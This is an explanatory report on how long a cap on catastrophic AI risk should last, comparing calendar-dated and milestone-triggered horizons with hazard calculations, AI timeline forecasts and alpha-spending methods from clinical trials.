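# When a catastrophic AI risk budget should end: fixed dates and milestones compared

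## What a catastrophic AI risk budget is and why it needs an end

A catastrophic AI risk budget is a cap on the total probability that AI development causes a catastrophe over a stated period. A catastrophe is harm from which society could not easily recover, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills very large numbers of people or an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. A government could impose the cap on a company, several companies could agree to share one, or a single company could adopt its own. Whoever sets the cap must decide how much risk to allow, who estimates the risk developers have already taken, and when the period ends. Without an end, the cap has no definite meaning.

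In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues adapt practices from aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Most of them work at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Under their framework, a developer first states a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. They write that a numerical tolerance can work as a "budget", which developers may "spend" by dividing the permitted risk among different capabilities. A company that wants better coding models might set aside a larger share for AI-enabled cyberattacks and leave less for everything else.

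Developers cannot observe the probability of a disaster directly, so Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for danger, usually tracked through a model's capabilities, and one for protection. In their invented example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must maintain a specified level of information security to keep the risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% a year. A developer that cannot provide this protection must pause development until it can.

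The tolerance in that example is a rate per year, not a total. Another of their examples allows no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Over a decade, that tolerance permits about a 65% chance of at least one such incident. A cap on the total needs a horizon, which is the period from the budget's start to the date or event that ends it. An annual tolerance is in effect a budget with a one-year horizon that renews each year.

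Banerjee and Raju (2026) use "risk budget" differently in *CENTRY*, to mean a limit on the expected harm from each component of an AI system (its data, hardware and model). They want a monitor to enforce this limit throughout the system's operating life, and they do not discuss when it should end.

### Hazard and how it adds up

Adding up risk over time requires a hazard, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a small example. If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the twelve months) is 0.12. The probability of catastrophe within the year is slightly lower, about 11%, because the hazard in December matters only if the world got through the eleven months before it. In general, a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of

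P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. For small risks P and H nearly coincide, and for large ones they drift apart: a 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386.

The conversion is useful because hazards can be added across years. Adding probabilities would overstate the risk, since two successive years that each carry a 40% chance of catastrophe give a 64% chance over both years, not 80%. An assessor working in hazard can subtract what a developer has used from its budget. A 5% budget converts to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.95), or about 0.051, so a developer that has used 0.03 has about 0.021 left.

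Gan also distinguishes two sources of hazard. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it accrues every month the model is there. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances rather than how fast. A pause in development removes step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard of existing models continues, so the developer still uses up its risk budget, only more slowly.

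### Why a percentage needs a period

People who discuss AI risk often use the shorthand "p(doom)" for the probability of an AI-driven catastrophe, a term that doesn't specify a time period. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) quotes an estimate that does, from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. He put the probability at more than 10% "within the next decade". Specifying the decade makes it possible to convert his estimate to an average hazard of at least 0.01 a year.

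The same total probability of catastrophe can correspond to different monthly hazard rates. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a takeoff period. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses this term for the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Doubling the assumed period from 18 months to 36 requires refitting the model's hazard to keep the total at 75%. That total means an average hazard of about 0.077 a month over 18 months and half that over 36.

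The period also changes what a developer may do. Suppose one developer has a budget of 5% over five years, and another has 5% until someone solves alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Both budgets allow a cumulative hazard of 0.051. The first developer can spread this evenly at about 0.01 a year for five years, after which this budget no longer constrains it. The second doesn't know how many years its budget must last. If it expects a solution in two years, it may run at 0.026 a year, and if the solution then takes ten years, it will have used up its budget eight years early. If it plans for twenty years, it has to hold the hazard to a quarter of the first developer's rate, and it may turn out to have been far more cautious than the cap required.

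Older safety regulation avoids this problem by attaching each limit to a unit of exposure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation standard, under which the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Neither limit needs an end date, because regulators expect people to go on flying and generating power indefinitely, and after an accident they can investigate and tighten the rules. That kind of correction is impossible after an irreversible catastrophe, which is the main reason to cap the total risk as well as the rate.

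### Dates, milestones and backstops

A calendar-dated horizon ends on a date set in advance, such as 31 December 2031. A milestone-triggered horizon ends when someone judges that a specified event has happened, such as an AI system reaching a certain capability level, a verified alignment result or an international agreement.

The definition must include the judgement because an event closes a horizon only when a person or body declares it, and they can be wrong. A false declaration is a finding that developers have reached the milestone when the condition it stands for does not hold. This would happen if an alignment method passed every agreed test and then failed on the next generation of models.

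Rule-makers can combine the two designs by adding a backstop date to a milestone. The budget ends on that date if nobody has declared the milestone met by then, as in "until an alignment method passes independent tests, or the end of 2031 at the latest".

A fixed end date is easy to apply because nobody has to estimate or interpret it. Assessors do have to estimate the hazard, and therefore how much of the budget has been used, and someone has to interpret a milestone. However, the danger may end before or after the chosen date, a problem that grows with uncertainty about how fast AI will develop.

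### What happens when the horizon closes, or the money runs out

Setting an end point for the budget determines when the accounting stops, but not what developers may do afterwards. They could be allowed to continue without a cap. A new budget could begin, as it does at the start of a company's financial year. Or they could have to stop the risky activity, as a driver must stop driving when their licence expires.

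What should happen when a budget ends depends on what we can infer about the danger from the closing event. Lifting the limits makes sense after a milestone that indicates that the danger has ended, such as a verified alignment result. It is a poor response to a capability milestone, because the cap would disappear just as the systems became more dangerous. A capability level works better as the point at which developers must stop or accept a stricter budget. A date carries no information about danger, so the cautious choice when it arrives is to stop or set a new budget. But each renewal permits more risk, and four successive five-year budgets of 5% allow a total of about 19% over twenty years.

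Exhaustion occurs when developers spend the whole budget before the horizon closes. A developer with a budget of 5% over five years that runs at a hazard of 0.02 a year exhausts it after about two years and seven months, and has no risk left to spend for the remaining two years and five months. The developer knows how long it will have to wait if the horizon closes on a calendar date, but not if it closes at a milestone. The wait for a milestone could become permanent if reaching it takes research that itself carries risk.

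This is harsher than the hold that Campos and colleagues describe, which ends once the developer's protections meet the threshold. Better protections would slow the developer's future use of its budget but would not restore what it had already used. Halting training would not be enough to comply either, because existing models still carry state hazard. The developer might have to withdraw some of them.

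The risk that a developer in this position has taken should still count against it, even though it got through two and a half years without a catastrophe. Survival may give assessors some reason to lower their estimate of future hazard, but a rule that restored the budget after every survived risk would not limit total risk. The developer could take a 5% gamble, survive it, and take another, for as long as no catastrophe occurred.

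When a budget runs out also depends on someone's estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and they warn that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low ones. They therefore recommend that thresholds inform decisions about AI development without determining them. A budget strengthens the incentive because every low estimate postpones when the developer has to stop.

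Failing to state what happens when a budget ends does the most damage at the backstop date. Suppose a budget runs until somebody verifies an alignment result, "or the end of year five at the latest". That phrase could mean either that the limits lift or that the risky activity halts. Suppose also that the limits hold the hazard to 0.01 a year and that unrestricted development would carry 0.1 a year (both numbers are invented). If year five ends with no verified result and the backstop lifts the limits, developers move to the higher hazard even though alignment research has not delivered. By the end of year ten the cumulative hazard is 0.55, which is a 42% chance of catastrophe. If the backstop instead halts the risky activity, and the halt brings the hazard close to zero, the chance stays near 5%.

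The two versions also give developers different incentives. A developer that wants fewer restrictions can wait for a backstop that lifts them. If the backstop would instead halt its work, the developer has to obtain a declaration first, which gives it a reason to fund alignment research but also to press for a false declaration. A halt has drawbacks, including the benefits people forgo, and it will not bring the hazard near zero if rivals not covered by the rule continue their work.

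### How far developers are from adopting one

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that frontier AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Companies that had thresholds mostly defined them by what a model can do. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Twelve AI developers have since published safety frameworks that explain how they manage catastrophic risk.

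*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from the SaferAI framework. On setting a risk tolerance, almost every company scored below 10%, except Meta at 22%, OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Even these three are far from having a budget. xAI specifies a scale of harm from misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but sets no tolerance for loss of control. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but does not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. No company combines a probability with a severity. Without a probability, a developer has no risk budget and so no reason to ask when one should end.

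These scores should be read cautiously because SaferAI researchers produced both the benchmark and the marks, and they assessed companies' published commitments rather than their internal practices. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, since it draws on industries that have had decades to develop their methods.

The marks are also becoming dated, because they cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic justified the rewrite mainly as a response to a collective action problem, in which catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do.

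More recent evidence shows little sign of movement towards a budget. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which draws on evidence up to 3 June 2026, a panel of outside experts gave no company better than a B− for its safety framework. The institute found that the frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a coordinated pause, but the institute points out that such proposals do not define what would trigger or lift a pause, or who would decide. Researchers have not settled the underlying questions either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists how to set risk criteria and how to decide which risks to accept among the field's unresolved problems.

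No developer or government appears to have adopted a catastrophic risk budget with a stated end. The nearest proposal is the AI Futures Project's suggested cap on existential risk, for example 1% per company per month. The closest available evidence on how an ending works in practice comes from others who had to choose whether a rule should depend on a date or on somebody's finding, though none of them was capping the probability of a catastrophe. They include statisticians who ration the chance of error in clinical trials, OpenAI and Microsoft in a contract clause about artificial general intelligence, governments in international agreements, and the European Union in deciding when parts of its AI Act should apply.

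## How uncertainty about timelines affects each kind of horizon

Forecasts of when AI will reach advanced capabilities differ by decades, so any fixed date is likely to fall before or after the danger ends. If everyone knew how long AI development would stay dangerous, the choice between a date and a milestone would matter little, because rule-makers could set the date accordingly and both horizons would end on the same day.

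A fixed end date makes a risk budget too loose if the danger lasts longer than expected, and too strict if it ends sooner. For example, a developer with a 5% budget over five years can spread it evenly by running at about 1.03% a year. If the danger lasts ten years and the developer keeps to that rate, the total risk comes to 9.75%, nearly twice the original cap, although the developer never exceeded the rate the cap allowed. If the danger ends after two years, the developer has incurred only 2.03% and could have run at about 2.6% a year while staying within 5%.

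In both cases the developer at least knew from the first day how fast it could use up its risk budget. With a milestone-triggered horizon, it has to forecast how long the milestone will take to arrive before it can work out that rate.

### Why the average wait matters more than the median

Suppose the horizon closes when somebody verifies an alignment result that ends the danger, and that this happens after an unknown time T. If the developer runs at a constant hazard h, the probability of a catastrophe before the milestone is

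P = 1 − E[e^(−hT)]

where E stands for the average over all the values T might take. For small risks this is close to h multiplied by the mean of T.

Forecasters usually publish a median, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. A median doesn't show how much later the event could happen. This matters a great deal for difficult research, because a result cannot arrive before today but could take several decades.

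A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, has this lopsided shape. With a median of five years and a log standard deviation of 1, it gives an 18% chance that the wait is under two years, a 24% chance that it is over ten and a 10% chance that it is over eighteen. The long waits pull the mean up to about 8.2 years.

A developer that sets its rate from the median wait will run a risk of 1.03% a year and about 7.6% in total. (Multiplying the hazard by the mean wait gives 8.5%, which is slightly too high because the approximation is less accurate over long waits.) If it divides its budget by the mean instead, the risk is 0.62% a year and about 4.8% in total. A rate based on the mean keeps the total within budget for any distribution, provided the hazard is no higher when the wait is long.

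Actual AI forecasts can be even more lopsided. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's August forecasts for an "Automated Coder", an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, less than three and a half years away, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. That tail alone adds at least 4.4 years to his mean wait, and his published percentiles together imply a mean of at least six years. A budget that closed at this milestone would have the same problem with its rate, although the arrival of an Automated Coder would not end the danger.

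The expected wait for a milestone can also grow as time passes. In the lognormal example, it is 8.2 years at the start, but if five years go by without the milestone, the expected remaining wait is 8.9 years, because five years without a result are evidence that the problem is hard. The AI Futures Project made a related point when a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce its uncertainty. It expected so on average, but said it might become less confident if timelines came to look longer, because the uncertainty would spread over more years.

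This creates a difficulty for whoever enforces the cap. A developer running at 0.62% a year satisfies a 5% cap when it starts. If five years pass without a milestone and a regulator recalculates, the developer has already taken about 3% risk and can expect to take about another 5%. This is consistent with the original plan, because the average it used included long waits like this one. But if the cap applies to the risk already taken plus the risk still expected, the developer must now cut its rate to about 0.23% a year. A milestone-triggered budget therefore has to specify whether 5% limits the total risk expected at the outset or the total as recalculated along the way.

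### If the milestone never comes

A small chance that nobody ever reaches the milestone can make a risk cap impossible to meet at any constant hazard above zero. Suppose that chance is 10% and the cap is 5%. If the milestone never comes, a constant hazard makes a catastrophe certain eventually, so the total risk is at least 10%. Cutting the hazard to a hundredth of its level would only delay the catastrophe in that case.

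A developer can hold its annual risk constant only if the chance that the milestone never arrives is smaller than the budget, and even then the annual risk must be very low. If that chance is 4%, and the wait otherwise follows the same lognormal distribution, the developer can take on only about 0.13% risk a year.

Forecasters take very late outcomes seriously. The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) pools many people's predictions. In August 2025, it showed a 2.3% chance that no such system would appear before 2200. A budget that ended when such a system appeared would have a 2.3% chance of still being open in 2200, which is nearly half of a 5% cap. A verified alignment result could be at least as uncertain, because nobody knows whether one is achievable.

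A developer can keep within the cap by lowering its hazard over time. If the hazard starts at 1.03% a year and halves every three and a half years or so, it adds up to only 0.0513 over all future time, and the total risk stays within 5% even if the milestone never comes. But the hazard has to keep falling fast enough. If it instead drops to half its starting level after one year, a third after two and a quarter after three, it falls faster at first, but its sum grows without limit and exhausts the budget after about 147 years.

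Alternatively, the developer can halt when the budget is used up. If it runs at a hazard of 1.03% a year and halts after five years, the total risk stays at or below 5% regardless of when the milestone comes, provided that halting brings the hazard to zero. The budget then works much like one with a fixed end date, except that it can end early if the milestone comes first. Under the lognormal forecast, there is a 50% chance that the developer will have to halt before anyone reaches the milestone. To reduce that chance to 10%, it would have to spread the budget over eighteen years, at about 0.28% a year.

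### When the longest waits are also the most dangerous

In these calculations, the hazard and the length of the wait are unrelated, but the same facts about AI may determine both. If alignment is hard, each year of development is more dangerous and a solution takes longer to find.

Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In the first, the hazard is 0.5% a year and the danger lasts 2 years. In the second, the hazard is 2% a year and the danger lasts 14 years. The chance of catastrophe is about 1% in the first case and 24.4% in the second, which averages 12.7%. Multiplying the average hazard of 1.25% a year by the average duration of 8 years gives a cumulative hazard of 0.10, or only a 9.5% chance of catastrophe.

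An assessor who relied on the averages would conclude that cutting both hazards to about 51% of their original levels would satisfy a 5% cap. That cut would leave a 6.9% risk, so the developer would have to cut both hazards to about 36% to meet the cap.

A fixed end date does not remove the problem. In this example, the average risk over the first five years is just over 5%, so a developer would appear to be almost within the cap. Most of the risk comes later, in the hard worlds, where the danger continues for nine years after the budget ends.

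The relationship could also run the other way. Faster development might pack the same dangers into fewer years, raising the hazard in each. If the dangerous worlds in the example are the short ones (2% a year for 2 years, against 0.5% a year for 14), the total falls to 5.3%. To set a rate, assessors therefore need to estimate how the hazard and the end date move together, as well as forecasting each one. This is harder to do from published forecasts because forecasters usually report one quantity at a time.

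A budget may also lengthen the wait it is meant to cover. The forecasts in the fuller text of the AI Futures Project's August update assume that AI progress will go as fast as is technically feasible, so a cap that slowed developers down would make them too early. If reaching the milestone takes a fixed amount of risky work, working at half the speed halves the annual hazard and doubles the wait, so the total risk is unchanged. If that work carries a total risk of 8%, a developer can reach the milestone within a 5% budget only by making the work itself safer, whatever its speed.

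### How quickly a forecast date goes stale

Rule-makers who wanted a calendar date would probably take it from a forecast. The AI Futures Project did something similar in its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the group began writing.

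Such medians have moved a long way in a short time. The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for an Automated Coder, from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and its August successor, and successive Metaculus estimates for the first "weakly general" AI system.

| Forecast | Earliest | Next | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | late 2029 (around January 2026) | mid-2028 (April 2026) | November 2027 (August 2026) |
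| Lifland, Automated Coder | early 2032 (around January 2026) | mid-2030 (April 2026) | January 2030 (August 2026) |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | April 2027 (August 2025) | October 2027 (October 2025) | August 2028 (July 2026) |

The AI Futures medians moved about two years earlier in eight months. The April revision came largely from measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the length of coding task that models can complete. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for this length from 5.5 months to 4. Over roughly the same period, the Metaculus date moved sixteen months later. It had already moved in both directions, and in February 2025 it stood at October 2027, six months later than its August figure. The two groups are forecasting different events, so both could be right, but they would have given a rule-maker choosing a date opposite advice about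 whether to bring it forward.

If a milestone arrives before the fixed date chosen to approximate it, the budget must also cover the period after the milestone. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a government had set a 5% risk budget for development up to an Automated Coder, with an end date of 31 December 2029 based on Kokotajlo's median. The developer could have taken on about 1.28% risk a year. If the Automated Coder then arrived in November 2027, the developer would have used less than half its budget, but the rest would have to cover the next two years, including the takeoff. At the hazard rate of 0.077 a month that *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes for an 18-month takeoff, the remaining budget would last about eleven days.

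If a government had instead used the Metaculus date of April 2027, and the estimate made in July 2026 proves right, the budget would end sixteen months before the capability arrives. Depending on what the rule requires when the budget ends, developers would either be free of its limits as they approached the capability or have to halt well before reaching it.

Later forecasts shortened timelines further. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

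The main cause was a METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, largely because of AI. From this the group inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. In early March, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR similarly reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her 14 January software forecasts for all of 2026 already felt "much too conservative".

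These revisions may also be too strong. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. He finds that the length of task AI could reliably complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than such forecasts predicted. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

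Other forecasts are much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the median expert forecast for artificial general intelligence at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That accounts for some of the gap from the AI Futures dates, but probably not all of it.

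The permitted annual risk depends heavily on whose forecast sets the end date. Starting in November 2026, a 5% budget that ran to 2050 would allow a constant hazard of about 0.2% a year, while one that ran only to the end of 2027 would allow about 4.5% a year. A developer that wants to move quickly therefore gains from a forecast that the period will be short, even though a short timeline is usually a reason for more caution. Rule-makers could let the date move as forecasts change, but someone would then have to decide which forecasts to follow, and developers would have as much reason to influence that decision as they would to influence the declaration of a milestone.

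### Does the danger end at all?

A milestone-triggered horizon makes sense only if the dangerous period has an end. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies this question for technology in general. It considers existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In the paper's basic model, the hazard depends on the level of technology, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. A constant hazard adds up without limit and makes catastrophe certain, so the hazard must fall towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite.

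Anyone who expects a long human future and thinks the current risk is high must believe that the risk is temporary, a view known as the "time of perils" hypothesis. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people have largely asserted this hypothesis without defending it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take the criticism seriously and concede that if technology has raised the risk in the past, hoping for a reversal "may seem naive".

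They reply that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. In a second model, a planner can reduce risk by giving up part of society's potential consumption. Early on, people are poor and losing consumption hurts them, so the planner adopts dangerous technologies as they arrive. Later, people have more to lose and value extra consumption less, so the planner gives up more of it for safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, even though each new technology would raise it if policy did not change.

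The hazard is proportional to A^α x^β, where A is the level of technology, x is the share of potential consumption that society keeps, and β is larger than α. Consumption is A times x, so if society holds consumption steady while technology advances, x must shrink in inverse proportion to A, and the hazard falls as A^(α−β). If technology grows at a steady rate, the hazard declines exponentially and its sum over time is finite.

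Thorstad criticised the version of the model in an earlier draft of the paper, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the current version is robust to his criticism. The model gives a reason why danger might pass, which a bare assertion of the hypothesis does not. However, the result depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption declines and on a planner who can set policy for everyone, which competing AI developers cannot do.

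Even if the reply succeeds, a finite total hazard is a much weaker condition than a 5% cap on risk. Suppose the hazard starts at 1.03% a year, technology grows by 2% a year, and β exceeds α by 1 (all invented numbers). If society devotes all its growth to safety, the hazard falls by about 2% a year. Summed over all time, it comes to 0.513, which is finite but means a 40% chance of catastrophe. Humanity could therefore be in a time of perils that ends, and still be certain to exceed a 5% budget without much stronger measures.

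Trammell and Aschenbrenner also conclude that moving faster reduces risk if the hazard depends only on the level of technology, which seems to undermine the case for slowing down. The risk at each level is then the hazard there multiplied by the time society spends at it. A dangerous stretch of technology that takes ten years to cross at 1.03% a year carries a 9.75% risk, and crossing it in five years reduces that to 5%. Stopping inside the stretch for good would make catastrophe certain. A developer that halted when its risk budget ran out but left its dangerous systems running would face this problem.

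The argument holds only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. The paper that makes it also gives a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed calendar schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the cumulative hazard goes from finite to infinite. AI could follow this pattern if alignment research needs a certain number of years and faster models do not shorten that time.

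Going faster does not reduce Gan's step hazard in the same way, because that hazard comes from developing new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) call this transition risk in their conference slides, *Existential Risk and Growth*, and list "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example. In the simplest case, the total transition risk does not depend on the speed of development. A budget for this risk would work better if it counted training runs or capability gains instead of years, much as some clinical trials allocate their allowed chance of error according to how much evidence they have collected.

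AI probably carries both state and step hazard, and a milestone may end one without the other. An alignment result might make it safe to train new models while older, less reliable ones remain in use. Whoever defines the milestone therefore needs to specify how low the remaining hazard must be. A residual hazard of 0.1% a year is about a tenth of 1.03%, but over a century it adds a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, nearly twice the original budget. For comparison, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the hazard of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% over a century.

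## Clinical trials: spending an error budget by date or by evidence

Medical statisticians have used something close to a risk budget for decades. Before a trial starts, they cap the probability of a false positive, a finding that a drug works when it does not. The cap is often 5%, or 2.5% for a test that looks only for benefit. If the researchers analyse the data once, at the end, that analysis uses the whole budget. But they often have good reason to look earlier. If a heart drug saves lives, for example, patients in the comparison group are dying without it while the trial continues.

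Each time researchers test a trial's data, they raise the chance that an ineffective drug will pass. If they test at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, an ineffective drug has about an 8% chance of passing at least once. With five evenly spaced tests, the chance is about 14%. To keep the total chance at 5%, they have to divide that 5% among the tests and require stronger evidence at each one.

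Statisticians devised several ways to do this in the 1970s. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares them for a trial with five evenly spaced looks, using the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug does nothing. Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires a very low p-value at the early looks and one below about 0.04 at the last. Both require researchers to fix the number and spacing of the looks in advance, which caused difficulties in a large trial of the heart drug propranolol.

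### A trial that reviewed its data by the calendar

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial randomly assigned 3,837 patients to propranolol or a placebo and compared deaths. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes how it ended. An independent board planned to review the results seven times, on calendar dates, with the last review in June 1982. At the fifth review, the difference in deaths came close to the O'Brien–Fleming threshold. At the sixth, in October 1981, the test statistic was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and the board stopped the trial after considerable discussion. The drug clearly worked for three years, but stopping early meant the trial could not show whether the drug worked for five.

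Some statisticians later criticised the procedure because the thresholds assumed equal numbers of deaths between reviews, but the board had scheduled its reviews by date. Simulations suggested that this made little difference to the error rate. It was harder to say what the board should have done if it had wanted an extra meeting between the fifth and sixth reviews, because the thresholds were valid only for the seven planned reviews.

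### The spending function

Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*, solved this problem with a spending function, α(t), which gives how much of the error allowance researchers may have used once a fraction t of the trial is complete. It rises throughout the trial, from zero at the start to the full allowance at t = 1. At each look, the statisticians subtract what earlier looks have used from α(t). They then set the threshold so that an ineffective drug's chance of crossing it for the first time at this look equals the difference. This calculation uses the timing of past looks but not future ones, so a board can add a meeting without exceeding the allowance.

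One of their functions closely reproduces the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds. For a 5% allowance it is

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a variable with a standard bell-curve distribution falls below x. At t = 1, Φ(1.96) is 0.975, so the function gives the full 0.05. At t = 0.5, the value in brackets rises to 2.77 and the function gives about 0.0056. At t = 0.3 it gives only about 0.0003.

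Lan and DeMets also proposed a function that resembles Pocock's method and one that spends the allowance evenly. The three differ greatly in how much they permit early on:

| Function | Spent at t = 0.3 | Spent at t = 0.5 | Spent at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming-type | 0.0003 | 0.0056 | 0.05 |
| Even spending | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Pocock-type | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.05 |

The Pocock-type function makes an early stop more likely, but it reduces the trial's chance of detecting a drug that works. Lan and DeMets recommend the O'Brien–Fleming type when long-term effects are a major concern, because it makes a very early stop unlikely.

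### When half the time has passed but only 30% of the events

The formula does not specify how to measure t. DeMets and Lan define it as the information fraction, the information collected so far divided by the total expected by the end. In a trial that compares deaths, this is roughly the share of the expected deaths that have occurred. If researchers don't know the total information, they can instead spend the allowance according to the share of calendar time that has passed, an alternative DeMets and Lan had examined in a 1989 paper on calendar time and information time. The researchers still use the information collected to calculate how closely the results of successive looks are related.

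Suppose researchers plan a four-year trial and expect 400 deaths, but after two years there have been only 120, or 30% of the expected total. By that point they can use up to 0.0003 of their error allowance on information time, or 0.0056 on calendar time, which is sixteen times as much. If this is their first look and the p-value is 0.002, the same evidence lets them stop the trial and declare success on calendar time but not on information time.

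Both methods keep the total chance of a false positive at 5%, but they have very different effects if the trial runs late. If deaths continue at 60 a year, the total will be 240 by the end of year four. On calendar time, the researchers will have used the whole allowance and cannot test again, even if they follow the patients until the 400th death. On information time, they will have used about 0.011 and have 0.039 left for the remaining 160 deaths, but the 400th death will come two years and eight months late.

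An AI risk budget could also use a spending function. If the function spread risk evenly across the work towards a milestone, a developer with a 5% budget could incur no more than 1.5% risk over the first 30% of that work, however long it took. Slower progress would therefore reduce the risk permitted per year.

### Trials that end at a number of events

Many trials close after a set number of events instead of on a fixed date. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) describes how these event-driven trials work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published this draft on behalf of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. Researchers often set no fixed observation period and follow all participants until enough events have occurred, because a trial's power to detect an effect depends on the number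 of events rather than the number of participants.

For example, the protocol *Effect of Helicobacter pylori eradication on remnant stomach neoplasms after curative gastrectomy* schedules the final analysis after about 66 events, with one earlier look at half that number. The p-value must be below 0.003 at the first look and 0.049 at the second. The first threshold is lower than 0.0056 because the test is two-sided and the researchers apply the function separately to benefit and harm, with 2.5% for each. If the number of events at either look differs from the plan, they recalculate the amount spent from the actual number.

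An event-driven trial can still end early. PARADIGM-HF, a trial of a heart failure drug, had interim analyses planned at one-third, one-half and two-thirds of its target number of events, and it stopped after the third analysis because the results had crossed the threshold for superiority. Event-driven trials can also end late if events are rarer than expected or recruitment is slow.

A sponsor (the company or institution responsible for a trial) that wants more events can wait longer or recruit more patients. Recruiting more patients ends the trial sooner, but researchers then observe each patient for less time. The E20 draft therefore asks sponsors to make sure they will still have enough data on longer-term effects. The same problem could arise with an AI milestone defined as a number of passed safety tests. A developer could reach it quickly by running many short tests and learn little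 about how its models behave over months of use.

When a trial ends on a fixed date, by contrast, nobody knows in advance how many events it will have collected. *Implementation of Group Sequential Logrank Tests in a Maximum Duration Trial* (Lan and Lachin, 1990) estimates t from the share of the planned patient exposure that has already accrued. If the risk of death is constant over time, this estimate tends to be slightly too low, so researchers spend their error budget a little more slowly than they could.

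### Preventing manipulation

Flexible timing lets a sponsor cheat. If its drug has almost crossed the threshold, the sponsor can hold the next look early, hoping the trend lasts a few more weeks. According to DeMets and Lan, deliberately abusing a spending function this way could double the error rate. With the most commonly used functions, though, even calculated attempts raised it no more than could reasonably happen by accident.

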